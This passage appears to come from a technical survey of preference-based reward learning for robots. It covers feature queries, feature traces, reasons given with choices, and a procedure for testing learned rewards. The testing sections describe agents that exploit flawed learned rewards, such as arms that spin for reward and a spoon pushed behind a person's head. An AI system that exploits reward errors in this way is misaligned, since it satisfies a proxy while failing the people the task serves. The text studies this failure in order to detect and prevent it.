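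People can't always say which feature mattered. In a simulation with one true reward, learning improved when users could skip the feature question if several features mattered about equally. After 40 queries, the probability on weights close to the true ones was at least 0.8, compared with 0.6 without skipping. But when the algorithm also predicted these skips while choosing queries, the probability fell to 0.23. Basu and colleagues suspect that volume removal, their rule for choosing queries, works badly with that prediction.

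### Learning from what people leave out

In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024), the person chooses between two examples, but also says which is better on each feature and describes in words which features mattered. For a pair of car trajectories, the questions would include "Which speed do you prefer?" and "Which distance from the other car do you prefer?"

The training loss combines the overall choice with the answers about single features:

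L = (1 − λ)L_choice + λL_features.

L_features applies the Bradley–Terry model to each feature's contribution to the reward. Peng and colleagues got the best results with λ = 0.5. If a feature has a fixed formula, a noiseless answer about it shows only the sign of its weight, so the relative sizes of the weights have to come from the overall choices and the descriptions.

The descriptions also provide information through what they omit. If someone explains a choice by mentioning only speed, Peng and colleagues infer that clearance didn't affect it. They then create an artificial comparison in which the two trajectories swap their clearance values and the person gives the same answer. If the original feature difference was (a, b), the new one is (a, −b). For the person to prefer the same trajectory both times, the weights must satisfy

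w₁a + w₂b > 0 and w₁a − w₂b > 0, and therefore w₁a > |w₂b|.

Strictly, the swap only means that speed outweighed clearance in this pair. But for any fixed speed weight, the combined logistic loss from the two comparisons is lowest when the clearance weight is zero. If a person rarely mentions a feature, these artificial comparisons therefore shrink its weight. This is right if the person doesn't care about the feature, but a passenger may also not mention safe distances because they take them for granted.

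The number of artificial comparisons grows quickly. If a person mentions only one of six features, there are 31 ways to swap some or all of the other five. One answer can therefore become 32 comparisons, 31 of which come from the assumption about unmentioned features rather than from the person.

Peng and colleagues tested the method on a task about choosing mushrooms with six features, including colour, smell and weight. With simulated answers, the full method needed the fewest examples to learn an accurate reward, and learning from choices alone did worst. The feature answers and the descriptions each helped on their own. The advantage was largest when only one of the six features mattered, as expected, since the method shrinks the weights of unmentioned features.

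In a second task, about booking flights, the descriptions came from an existing dataset of real people's remarks. GPT-4, a large language model, converted each remark into a list of relevant features. The full method again needed fewer examples than learning from choices alone.

The user study had 36 participants in three groups of 12, and each person answered 30 mushroom queries. Their answers produced the same pattern as the simulations. But the researchers gave participants a reward function and trained them to calculate scores from it. People who have just read a reward function probably describe the relevant features more completely than people explaining their own tastes.

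The results on effort are hard to interpret. The group that compared examples and features took longer and was more frustrated than the group that only compared examples. A third group, which also wrote descriptions, didn't differ significantly from the comparison-only group. Writing a description is unlikely to cancel out the effort of answering six extra questions, and groups of 12 are too small to show that two methods take equal effort. The tests have 11 degrees of freedom, whereas standard tests on two separate groups of 12 would have 22, so I would treat the p-values with some caution.

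### Teaching a missing feature by moving the robot

Choosing from a list can't help if the feature that matters isn't on it. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert et al., 2021) lets people teach the missing feature by moving the robot. In a *feature trace*, the person guides the robot from a state where the feature is strong to one where it is weak. To teach closeness to a laptop, for example, someone holds the robot's arm above the laptop and moves it away until the distance feels comfortable. They repeat this from other heights and in other directions.

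The robot asks for traces when a person's push leads to a low estimate of choice consistency, which suggests that its features can't explain the push. A neural network f then learns the new feature from the order of the states in each trace. For an earlier state s and a later state s′, the model is

P(s has more of the feature than s′) = σ(f(s) − f(s′)).

This is the Bradley–Terry model again, applied to the amount of a feature in two states instead of the reward of two trajectories. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, the journal version of the work, reports an average of 31 states per trace, which gives 465 ordered pairs per trace, or 4,650 for ten traces. These pairs are far from independent, since the 30 pairs of neighbouring states imply all the others, but a trace still contains much more information about a feature than a single choice.

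The order within each trace doesn't put different traces on the same scale. The network could assign values from 5 to 3 along one trace and from 1 to 0 along another. A second part of the loss therefore trains the network to give a probability of 0.5 when comparing the starting states of two traces, or their final states, which treats the two states as equal. If a person can't start where the feature is strongest, they can enter a percentage for how strong it is at the starting point.

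Once the network has learned the feature, the robot adds it to the list with a weight of zero and returns to the push that it couldn't explain. It updates the weight using

new weight = old weight + α × (feature total after the push − feature total before it).

If the push lowers the total closeness to the laptop from 8 to 3 and α is 0.1, the weight falls from 0 to −0.5 and the robot starts to avoid the laptop. The published rule subtracts the difference, which is right for a cost but not for a reward. The robot could also learn the weight from comparisons, since the learned feature works with any method that accepts a feature list.

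#### Data needs compared with learning from raw state

Bobu and colleagues tested feature traces on a real robot arm that had two features and lacked a third. They compared the method with a neural network that learned the reward from demonstrations, using the same two features and the raw state, which was 27 numbers giving the positions of the robot's joints and nearby objects. Their method received up to ten traces, and the network received up to ten demonstrations, which were longer, averaging 61 states.

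The researchers measured generalisation by comparing each learned reward with the true one on 10,000 random states, many of them far from the training data. The method with feature traces was more accurate at every amount of data, and it kept improving with more traces. The network trained on demonstrations didn't improve steadily, and its results varied more depending on which demonstrations it received. Four traces were enough to learn a simple feature such as height above the table. For a more complicated feature, which penalised passing over or between two objects, the method learned only the general shape from ten traces.

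The journal version also tested teaching a whole reward from scratch. For rewards with one, two and three features, the person provided up to ten traces per feature, plus one, two and three demonstrations respectively. The raw-state network received up to 10, 20 and 30 demonstrations. The two methods led to equally good behaviour when height above the table was the only feature, but feature traces led to better behaviour with two or three features.

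Bobu and colleagues attribute the advantage partly to the states that the traces cover. A trace starts with a cup of coffee directly above a laptop, for example, whereas a good demonstration never puts it there and so gives little direct information about how bad that would be. Traces also let a learner work out what a feature means separately from how much it matters. With demonstrations, it has to learn both together. The same is true of comparisons, so traces might have a similar advantage over a network trained on choices, but neither paper tested this.

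People without experience of the method could teach features too. In a user study, 12 people with technical backgrounds used a mouse to drag a simulated arm, recording ten traces for each of three features. Their features were much closer to the experts' than to random ones. When the robot lacked only one feature, rewards that used the participants' version of it were more accurate than the raw-state network's, even though that network learned from expert demonstrations on the real robot. When participants taught every feature, their rewards were not reliably more accurate than the network's. Errors in the individual features may have added up, and many of those errors may have come from using a mouse to move an arm in three dimensions.

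The study made teaching easier in other ways. The researchers told participants which feature to teach, and experts supplied the corrections and demonstrations that set the weights. Training on positions and orientations together worked badly because the two were correlated in the data, so the published results use one or the other. This meant someone had to know which kind of input the missing feature depended on.

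Traces also work only for features that depend on a single state. A person could use one to teach closeness to another car, but not jerkiness, unless the state included the car's recent acceleration. Bobu and colleagues note that people may not know how to demonstrate abstract features such as comfort.

In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, the robot does not ask people about features. It makes slightly altered copies of the trajectory a person has shown it, and a neural network learns to score the original above the copies. The person doesn't have to teach each feature separately, but the network has to learn the features on its own.

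### Reasons in the person's own words

Teaching a feature by hand takes effort, and a short sentence may be enough to show a neural network which feature matters. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) attach a written reason to each choice, such as "because it avoids collisions". They do this to keep the network from relying on something that merely accompanies the preferred trajectories.

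A language model that stays fixed during training converts the reason into a list of numbers e, and the description of the task into another list t. A trainable network converts each trajectory into a list φ(τ) of the same length, and the reward is φ(τ)·t. The method then splits φ(τ) into a part that points in the same direction as the reason and a remainder at right angles to it:

φ_reason = (φ·e / ‖e‖²)e, φ_rest = φ − φ_reason.

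The first part of the loss fits the person's choice using only the reward from φ_reason. The second part limits the role of φ_rest. In the strict version, φ_rest should contribute the same reward to both trajectories. In the looser version, φ_reason only has to account for more of the preference than φ_rest does. A third part prevents φ_reason from accounting for nearly all the reward.

Suppose a person prefers a trajectory because the robot picked up the larger cube, and that cube was also red. For simplicity, let the first number in each list represent size and the second represent redness. The reason is then (1, 0). If the task is (0.8, 0.6) and the chosen trajectory's list exceeds the other's by (0.2, 1), the reward difference is

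0.8 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.76.

The network predicts the choice correctly, but 0.60 of the difference comes from redness and only 0.16 from size. The strict version adds a penalty of 0.60² = 0.36 for the redness part. The first part of the loss uses only the 0.16, which gives the person's choice a probability of 0.54, so training also increases the size part. Real sentences don't fit such neat axes, but the calculation is the same.

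Hwang and colleagues tested this with simulated robots that had to handle the larger of two cubes. In each training task, the larger cube always had the same colour. The researchers then swapped the colours and measured how often the learned reward still preferred the correct trajectory. The networks received either the state of the simulation or camera images.

| Training data and method | Picking, from states | Placing, from states | Picking, from images |
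|---|---|---|---|
| One task, choices only | 54% | 83% | 17% |
| Two tasks, choices only | 60% | 82% | 17% |
| Two tasks, reasons used as an extra score | 62% | 80% | 29% |
| Two tasks, reasons with the strict version | 82% | 94% | 71% |
| Two tasks, reasons with the looser version | 63% | 81% | 43% |

An accuracy of 17% is well below chance, so the image network trained on choices had learned to follow colour. The third row shows Peng and colleagues' method adapted to networks without listed features. The adapted method did little better than training on choices alone, so including reasons in the data isn't enough if the model can still fit the choices some other way.

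Training on four tasks raised the strict version's accuracy on picking from images to 96%. But when the networks learned four tasks from states, the strict version scored 86% on pulling the cube, compared with 91% for choices alone.

Which version works better depends on how much the trajectories differ beyond the stated reason. The strict version suits pairs that differ mainly in that reason, as in the cube tasks. In another test, the preferred trajectories differed in several ways and the background colour was the misleading clue. After the colours changed, the looser version scored 79% and 90% on two tasks, and the strict version scored 71% and 76%. Using choices from one task alone gave 23% and 11%.

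Reasons also helped on a task the network had never seen. After training on three related tasks, the strict version predicted 66% of the preferences on a fourth, compared with 55% for choices alone.

People may not need to explain every choice. When only a quarter of the training choices had reasons, the strict version still reached 78% accuracy on picking from states. Using 16 different wordings of the reason raised its accuracy from 82% to 87%, so the method didn't depend on a fixed phrase.

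A program, not people, made the choices and supplied the reasons in these experiments, and in the cube tasks the reason was always correct. In the tasks with several possible reasons, the program was more likely to name the feature that most favoured the chosen trajectory. Real people may mention several reasons, leave out the most important one or invent a plausible one afterwards. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that reasons could be unreliable or expensive to collect.

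### Telling people what to attend to

A robot can also tell the person which feature it is unsure about, an approach Merker, Walker and Bobu developed in *Asking Smarter Questions*. The robot first learns from demonstrations, which often teach some features better than others. For example, a person carrying coffee past a laptop may keep the cup well away from the laptop but pay little attention to someone standing nearby.

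The robot divides its features into those that the demonstrations taught well, those that matter but received poor supervision, and those that are irrelevant to the task. It identifies the poorly supervised features from how they vary in the demonstrations, and a language model judges which features are irrelevant. The robot then changes its distribution over the weights before it asks any comparison queries. For example:

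| Feature | Average weight after demonstrations | Diagnosis | Distribution before the first query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to laptop | 0.6 | Taught well | Unchanged |
| Distance to person | −0.1 | Poorly supervised | Flat, with no preferred value |
| Distance to apple | 0.3 | Irrelevant | Concentrated near 0 |

Without this change, the robot would start with a mild belief that the user wants the cup close to people, and would have to use queries to correct it. With a flat distribution, most of the uncertainty is about the weight on distance to the person. The usual information-gain rule then favours pairs of trajectories that differ in that distance, so it does not need to change.

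The researchers tested this in two simulated scenes, each with four relevant features and four irrelevant objects. They scored the robot's top 20 trajectories with the true reward. Averaged over 20 combinations of scene and poorly supervised features, the new starting distribution beat standard active querying by 13.0% after five queries and 11.3% after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four queries in one combination.

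Most of the benefit seems to come from discarding the misleading weights on poorly supervised features. A version that only shrank the irrelevant weights also beat standard querying, but by less. However, if the robot mistakes a well-taught feature for a poorly supervised one and discards what it learned about it, it starts with a worse reward and needs several queries to recover.

#### What explanations add and what they hide

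The second part of the method is an explanation before each query, which names the poorly supervised features and asks the person to focus on them. The choice model changes to match:

P(choose τ_A) = σ(β₁w₁ψ₁ + β₂w₂ψ₂ + … + βₙwₙψₙ).

Each feature now has its own choice consistency. It is positive for the features named in the explanation and zero for the others, because the model assumes the person ignores those.

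If the explanation names only distance to the person, the answers mainly show that the user wants the cup farther from people. They can't show how much extra distance from the laptop would make up for being closer to the person. Consistent answers also keep increasing the weight on distance to the person. The method limits the length of the weight vector to 1, so if this weight reaches 0.9, the others together can have a length of at most 0.44. The robot may then start to neglect the laptop, even though it learned that feature well from the demonstrations.

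In the simulations, explanations helped at first when one feature was poorly supervised, but the robot's behaviour then got worse as it asked more queries. With two such features, the robot performed about as well with explanations as without them, perhaps because it could still learn from the answers how to trade one named feature off against the other.

The user study had 12 participants, who answered ten queries per task under four conditions, with the new starting distribution, explanations, both or neither. After ten queries, the new distribution and the explanations had each significantly improved the learned reward, and together they improved it by more than the sum of their separate effects. Explanations also made the queries easier to answer and their purpose clearer, and reduced the reported workload.

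Explanations may have helped real people more than simulated users because the simulated users already weighed every feature correctly. People have limited attention, and focusing on one feature probably made their answers more consistent. However, the researchers gave the robot the correct diagnosis of which features needed attention and told participants the task's goals. The study therefore doesn't show how well the method works when the robot's diagnosis is wrong or when people have their own preferences.

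Participants didn't rank the conditions with explanations significantly higher. One participant was unsure how much priority to give the named feature over the others, and another liked balancing the features independently. Merker and colleagues suggest broadening the explanation as the robot becomes more certain, but they haven't tested this with people. A simple alternative would be to drop the explanation after the first few queries, so that later answers can reveal the trade-offs.

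### Features proposed by language models

*Asking Smarter Questions* assumes that the robot already has a list of candidate features. One possible source is a language model that extracts features from a general description of the task, for which the paper cites *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*, a 2024 paper by Peng and other colleagues. EARS, the method that asks about imagined trajectories, also gets its features from language models.

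A language model can suggest a feature that the designer forgot, without taking any of the user's time. If asked what affects the comfort of a car ride, it might propose jerkiness. But someone still has to turn that word into a formula that uses data the car records, and check that the formula measures the right thing.

A longer list also makes learning harder, because each irrelevant feature adds a weight that the person's answers have to push towards zero, and chance patterns in a small number of answers can make the feature look important. Merker and colleagues reduce this problem by using a language model to identify irrelevant features, but the language model selects them based on the task, not the individual. If someone does care about the apple, the robot starts with strong evidence that they don't, and with explanations switched on, the choice model leaves the apple out altogether.

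Language models can also translate between people's words and a feature list, as GPT-4 did for the flight descriptions. GPT-4 could only mark which of the eight listed features mattered, so if a passenger had mentioned legroom, it could not have recorded that. Saving the remarks that match no feature would be an easy way to find out what the list lacks.

### Burden and missing features

These methods ask for very different amounts of work, and only some can add a feature that nobody had listed.

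| Method | What the person does | Can it add an unlisted feature? |
|---|---|---|
| Feature query | Picks one feature from a list after each choice | No |
| Feature comparisons with descriptions | Answers one question per feature and writes a description | No, although a description may mention one |
| Feature traces | Moves the robot about ten times per feature | Yes, if the feature depends on the state and the network's inputs contain it |
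| Written reasons | Explains some or all choices in a sentence | Partly, because the network learns its own features from the inputs |
| Explanations from the robot | Reads which feature to focus on | No |
| Language-model proposals | Nothing, though the designer has to check the features | Yes, if someone can write a formula for the feature |

No study has compared all these methods on the same task, so any ranking of how much work they add for people is approximate. Feature queries and explanations from the robot add the least work. The mushroom task required seven choices for every pair, so 30 pairs meant 210 choices and 30 descriptions instead of 30 choices. That approach would be impractical with dozens of features.

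Moving a robot by hand is physically harder than answering questions. Merker and colleagues compared their participants with a separate group who had corrected a robot by giving it demonstrations. On a standard workload questionnaire, physical demand averaged 3.8 for comparison queries and 31.7 for demonstrations, though overall workload didn't differ significantly. Feature traces also involve moving the robot, but they can be shorter than full demonstrations and so may be less tiring.

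Asking for a trace takes extra effort, so it makes most sense when there is already evidence of a missing feature. If someone repeatedly prefers one trajectory in pairs with equal feature totals, the designer can first ask why. An answer such as "the other one brakes too sharply" may be enough to write a formula for the missing feature. If the person can show the feature more easily than describe it, the robot can learn it from a few traces and then learn its weight from ordinary comparisons.

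## Testing a learned reward before using it

The usual first test of a learned reward is its accuracy on held-out comparisons, whether its features came from a designer, a neural network or a person's explanations. Those comparisons usually show the same kinds of trajectory as the training data. A planner or learning agent then searches for the trajectories that score highest, which may be unlike any the person judged.

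### How an accurate reward can mislead

Small, independent errors in a learned reward do little harm. Suppose true rewards vary across trajectories with a standard deviation of 1, and the learned reward adds independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. The learned reward would order about 85% of pairs correctly. The trajectory it ranks first out of 10,000 would have a true reward about 3.4 standard deviations above average, compared with 3.9 for the best one available.

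Errors in a learned reward are much more dangerous if they grow outside the range of the comparisons. Suppose a robot arm has to reach for a cup, and the person cares only about how close its hand gets, so the true reward is 2 × closeness. The model has two features, closeness (from 0 to 1) and arm speed. The better reaches also happened to be faster, and the two features have equal values in every recorded trajectory. Weights of (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2) then make identical predictions on these trajectories, and a fit that favours short weight vectors gives (1, 1).

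| Trajectory | Closeness | Speed | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A poor reach in the data | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| The best reach in the data | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| The optimiser's choice, spinning away from the cup | 0.1 | 5 | 0.2 | 5.1 |

The learned reward predicts every held-out choice correctly, but so would speed alone. Optimising the learned reward makes the arm spin, because the arm can move five times as fast as it did in the data.

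The same concern applies to other kinds of learned reward. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, warns that accuracy on existing records doesn't ensure reliability once optimisation reaches new states. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) notes that language model developers often measure a reward model's accuracy on fixed benchmarks, but during training it scores only the responses of the model being trained, which may be quite different from those in the benchmarks.

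### Causal confusion in simulated robots

Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied this problem systematically in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They use the term *reward misidentification* for cases where a learned reward has low test error but leads to poor behaviour when an agent optimises it.

The three main tasks were simulations. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm moves its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot brings a spoonful of food to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching, it scratches a spot on a person's arm. Each task had a known true reward, which supplied the answers to the comparisons.

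To produce varied trajectories, the researchers trained an expert agent on the true reward and then replaced between 0% and 100% of its actions with random ones. Comparing every pair among 40, 120 or 324 trajectories gave training sets of 780, 7,140 or 52,326 comparisons. The test set contained all 1,770 pairs among 60 other trajectories. The reward network had two hidden layers, with 128 and 64 units. The researchers then trained a new agent on the learned reward for a million steps and averaged the results over three runs.

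For the largest training set, the table compares agents trained on the learned reward with agents trained on the true one.

| Task | Test accuracy | Agent trained on | Score under learned reward | Score under true reward | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | Learned reward | 45.0 | −42.7 | 10% |
| | | True reward | 3.4 | −5.6 | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | Learned reward | 277.2 | −27.4 | 60% |
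| | | True reward | 124.0 | 128.9 | 99% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | Learned reward | 16.6 | −47.2 | 1% |
| | | True reward | 10.3 | 248.4 | 97% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward gave a higher score to the agent that performed worse, so the optimisation had worked and the reward was wrong.

In Reacher, the arm folded up and spun. In the training data, high speed was slightly correlated with high reward, so the network learned a small positive slope for speed. Spinning took the speed so far outside its usual range that even this small slope produced a large reward. In Feeding, most training trajectories approached the mouth from the front, and the network learned to reward a smaller *signed* distance between spoon and mouth. That distance keeps falling after the spoon passes the mouth, so the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head.

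In Feeding, more data raised the success rate from 6% with 780 comparisons to 44% with 7,140 and 60% with 52,326. In the other two tasks, the success rate never exceeded 10%. In a fourth task, landing a spacecraft, test accuracy was also high but the flying was very poor.

Half Cheetah, in which a simulated animal runs, was an exception. Its true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which the network received directly. With the largest training set, the learned reward scored the expert at 816 and the new agent at only 191. The agent still ran badly, but the learned reward ranked the two correctly, so the optimiser probably caused the poor performance.

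#### What made it better or worse

Tien and colleagues found that removing *distractor features*, meaning inputs that don't affect the true reward, greatly improved behaviour in Reacher. The more distractors they left in, such as joint angles and speeds, the worse the arm performed. Removing them didn't help in Feeding, because the main false pattern there involved the distance between spoon and mouth, which does affect the true reward.

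Noise in the answers made behaviour much worse while test accuracy stayed high. The researchers tried answers drawn from the Bradley–Terry model, random mistakes in 10% of answers, simulated users who gave less weight to earlier rewards, and users who skipped pairs of poor trajectories. In one set of Bradley–Terry experiments, fewer than 3% of the labels were wrong, yet adding more noisy data seemed to make behaviour worse. Noise was less harmful in the jet simulations of Bewley and colleagues, but those used different tasks and collected comparisons while the agent was learning.

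Hiding relevant information from the reward network was especially damaging. In Feeding, an agent trained on a learned reward succeeded 97% of the time when the network could observe the food (compared with 60% in the main experiment) and 4% when it couldn't. In the second case, the robot still brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. An agent trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without observing the food, so this information was needed only to learn the reward.

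Tien and colleagues compared learned and true rewards using EPIC, a distance measure that ignores certain differences that can't change the best behaviour. A larger network was closer to the true reward than a smaller one on states from the reward-learning data (0.210 compared with 0.233), but further from it on states that agents visited during optimisation (0.707 compared with 0.598). Testing only on states from the reward-learning data would therefore have favoured the network that was less accurate on the states agents visited.

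Reward learning failed on the Itch Scratching task even with no distractors, perfect answers and all the relevant information. A scratch counts only if the tool touches the right spot, moves far enough from its last point of contact and doesn't press too hard. The network received all these quantities but didn't learn how they combine. Adding a feature that directly indicated a successful scratch greatly improved performance.

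They also tried two remedies. One penalised the agent for visiting states unlike the training data, using a separate network to recognise such states. The agent exploited errors in that network too, and performance got worse. The other added comparisons of the agent's latest trajectories and updated the reward over 50 rounds, but behaviour remained poor. Christiano and colleagues had found that asking for comparisons throughout training helped, so this result shows only that the approach can fail.

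The experiments used simulated answers and only three runs per result, so the exact success rates are uncertain, but the gaps between the agents are too large for that uncertainty to change the main conclusion.

### What a short list of linear features avoids

Tien and colleagues tested neural networks, not linear rewards with a few hand-coded features. A short list of features avoids some of these problems. If the designer lists only the distance to the target and the effort of moving, the model can't reward joint speeds. If the distance is absolute, the model can't confuse "in front of the mouth" with "behind the head". The designer can also add a feature for a successful scratch. With few weights, the model is also less able to fit individual mistakes in the answers.

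A linear model can still go wrong if a relevant quantity is missing or if two listed features always vary together. As in the cup example, this can happen with only two weights. Noisy answers make the weights less certain but don't bias them if the features and the noise model are both right.

Linear rewards can also extrapolate badly, because even a small positive weight on a feature with no upper limit makes the reward unlimited. The driving features avoid this because each has a maximum value and the hand-coded weights can't be negative. The learned driving feature may still reach its maximum in the wrong places.

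### The case for showing bad behaviour

If people only compare acceptable trajectories, the algorithm gets little evidence about how bad a crash or a spill is. In *Position: Good Embodied Reward Models Need Bad Behavior Data*, Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) argue that this is a major weakness of current reward models for robots, and that researchers should collect and share more data on failures.

Researchers tested three general-purpose models that score a robot video against a written instruction. One was trained on successful demonstrations and artificially altered copies of them, one used GPT-5 to judge the video, and the third was a vision-language model fine-tuned to predict rewards. The researchers measured how often each model ranked pairs of real robot videos in the same order as human evaluators. Agreement was 72–77% for picking up and placing objects but only 52–62% for using tools.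 Guessing would give 50% in both cases.

The models tended to reward visible progress regardless of how the robot achieved it. In one video, two robot arms lifted a lid and moved it to the table, but knocked it into a bowl they had been instructed to avoid. All three models still gave high rewards.

Tian and colleagues then gave the GPT-5 method examples of failure. Written descriptions barely helped. Adding failure videos improved accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks, and adding a reward for each moment of those videos improved it by about 10% even on pouring and tool use. They chose these rewards using human preferences from the same benchmark, so the gain would be inflated if any of the example videos were also in the test.

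Producing failures deliberately can be dangerous and expensive, especially around people, but Tian and colleagues point out that robots already fail during debugging and normal use, and that researchers usually discard or withhold the recordings. They also recommend simulated failures, but only as a supplement to real ones, because simulators reproduce contact and rare events imperfectly. *Asking Smarter Questions* describes the same dilemma for comparison queries. Running arbitrary trajectories on a real robot is unsafe without a filter, but a filter leaves only acceptable behaviour, so the study showed its queries in simulation.

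A second objection is that a robot could estimate its own uncertainty and avoid unfamiliar behaviour. The position paper answers that, without examples of failure, it is very hard to measure how often a model rates bad behaviour as acceptable. Others might prefer explicit rules to learned rewards. Tian and colleagues accept that rules are easier to check and need less data, but say rules have been hard to scale to open-ended tasks. Rules can still work well for known dangers. For example, a hand-coded collision feature can penalise crashes even if the person has never compared trajectories that include one.

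Training on bad behaviour in general may not be enough. Tien and colleagues included entirely random trajectories in their training data, and their reward networks still failed. The data contained folded arms, which the networks ranked correctly, but few if any folded arms that were spinning fast. The most useful failures are therefore those that score highly under the current reward.

This also shows a drawback of the realistic queries in the driving study. Crashes in a simulator are harmless, and including a few queries that show them would give a network some evidence about what to avoid.

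### A test procedure

The first three steps need only comparisons. The fourth and fifth test the behaviour the reward produces, and the last helps explain any failures.

#### Split the data by trajectory

The same trajectory shouldn't appear in both the training and test sets. If 40 trajectories give 780 pairs and a random fifth of the pairs go into the test set, each trajectory still appears in about 31 training pairs. A model could memorise a score for each trajectory and order most of the test pairs correctly without learning what makes a trajectory good.

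Splitting by trajectory reduces the number of usable pairs. Holding out 12 of 60 trajectories leaves 1,128 training pairs and 66 test pairs, and the 576 pairs that mix the two groups are unusable. Slightly altered copies of a trajectory should stay in the same group as the original.

If accuracy is much lower with this split than with a random one, the model has probably memorised trajectories. More comparisons among the same trajectories won't fix that, so the designer should collect more varied trajectories or use a smaller network.

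#### Compare with a refitted linear model

The designer should refit the hand-coded weights on the same training answers as the network, then test both models on the same held-out pairs. Only the pairs on which they disagree show which is better. If the network isn't clearly better, the designer should keep the linear model. If it is, the designer can add a squared term or a product of two features to the linear model and see whether it then matches the network.

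#### Test pairs that separate correlated features

In the cup example, a close, slow reach with features (0.8, 0.2) has a true reward of 1.6, and a distant, fast one with features (0.3, 0.9) has 0.6. The learned reward puts them in the wrong order, at 1.0 and 1.2, so one comparison like this reveals an error that would not show up in thousands of ordinary ones.

The designer can find such pairs by looking for cases where quantities that usually rise and fall together move in opposite directions. In the cube experiments of Hwang and colleagues, a network trained on images of a robot pulling the larger cube predicted every preference correctly when the colours matched the training data, but only 5% after the researchers swapped the colours.

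If the model fails here, the designer should move some of these pairs into the training data and replace them in the test with new ones. If the person says one of the quantities is irrelevant, the designer can remove it from the inputs. Asking the person for reasons along with choices may also help.

#### Optimise the reward and have the person judge the result

Next, a planner searches in simulation for the highest-reward trajectory from each of several starting situations. The person compares each result with a sensible reference, such as the best trajectory from the hand-coded model, without knowing which is which. The learned reward also scores both.

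| Higher learned reward | Person prefers | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised trajectory | Optimised trajectory | No fault found |
| Optimised trajectory | Reference | The reward is wrong |
| Reference | Reference | The optimiser failed to find a good trajectory |
| Reference | Optimised trajectory | The reward is wrong, and the optimiser also failed |

This kind of check exposed user 3's unsafe trajectory in the driving study. It also shows when numerical scores exaggerate a difference between models. Bewley and colleagues plotted 500 flights for each of their best models, and one reward tree's flights looked almost the same as the neural network's, even though the tree's regret score was clearly worse.

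A person can't watch enough trajectories to rule out rare failures. In the Chase task, where 8 of 500 jet flights went too low, someone who watched 20 flights would have a 72% chance of seeing none that did. After 20 safe flights, the true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 14%. For known dangers, such as collisions, a program should check hundreds of trajectories while the person judges a smaller sample.

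If the reward is wrong, the designer can add the person's new choices to the training data, refit the model and repeat the test. Each round may well produce a new fault, in which case the designer needs to change the features or inputs. If the optimiser failed, it needs a longer search or more starting points, and new comparisons won't help.

#### Repeat the test in changed surroundings

The next step is to change one thing in the setting at a time, such as putting the other car in the left lane or emptying the road. *GIFT* (2026) warns that a learned reward may respond unpredictably to states containing elements it hasn't seen before. The planner should search again in each new setting, because a policy trained in the old setting can fail even if the reward is right.

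If the reward fails only in some settings, the new comparisons should focus on those. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that picks the query whose answer is expected to bring the remaining plausible rewards into closest agreement about trajectories from the place where the robot will work. Information gain, by contrast, treats uncertainty about every weight as equally important, even if some weights hardly affect behaviour there.

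In one simulation, the researchers queried users about a feeding robot with one type of arm and tested the learned reward on another type. Their method learned more from the same number of queries than choosing queries by information gain did. The users were simulated, however, and the method requires sample trajectories from the new setting. Until the reward passes testing in that setting, the robot should use it only in settings where it has already passed.

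#### Inspect slices of the learned feature

Finally, the designer can plot slices of the learned feature, as Katz and colleagues did, and of the whole reward. The fixed inputs should take their values from the trajectories the planner found, since a slice through ordinary driving may look fine even if the reward is wrong elsewhere. Marking where the training data lie shows which parts of the curve are guesses.

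The plots should show whether the reward changes direction in the right places. In Feeding, the reward should rise as the spoon moves forwards to the mouth and fall once the spoon passes it, but the learned reward kept rising. How much an input can change the reward depends on its range as well as the slope. Even a slope of 0.1 adds 4.9 to the reward at every time step if optimisation raises a speed from 1 to 50.

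If the curve has the wrong shape, the designer can change the input, for example from signed to absolute distance. If the reward keeps rising beyond the range of the data, the designer can cap the input or ask the person to compare trajectories from that region. Each of these changes produces a new reward, so the designer has to repeat the earlier steps.
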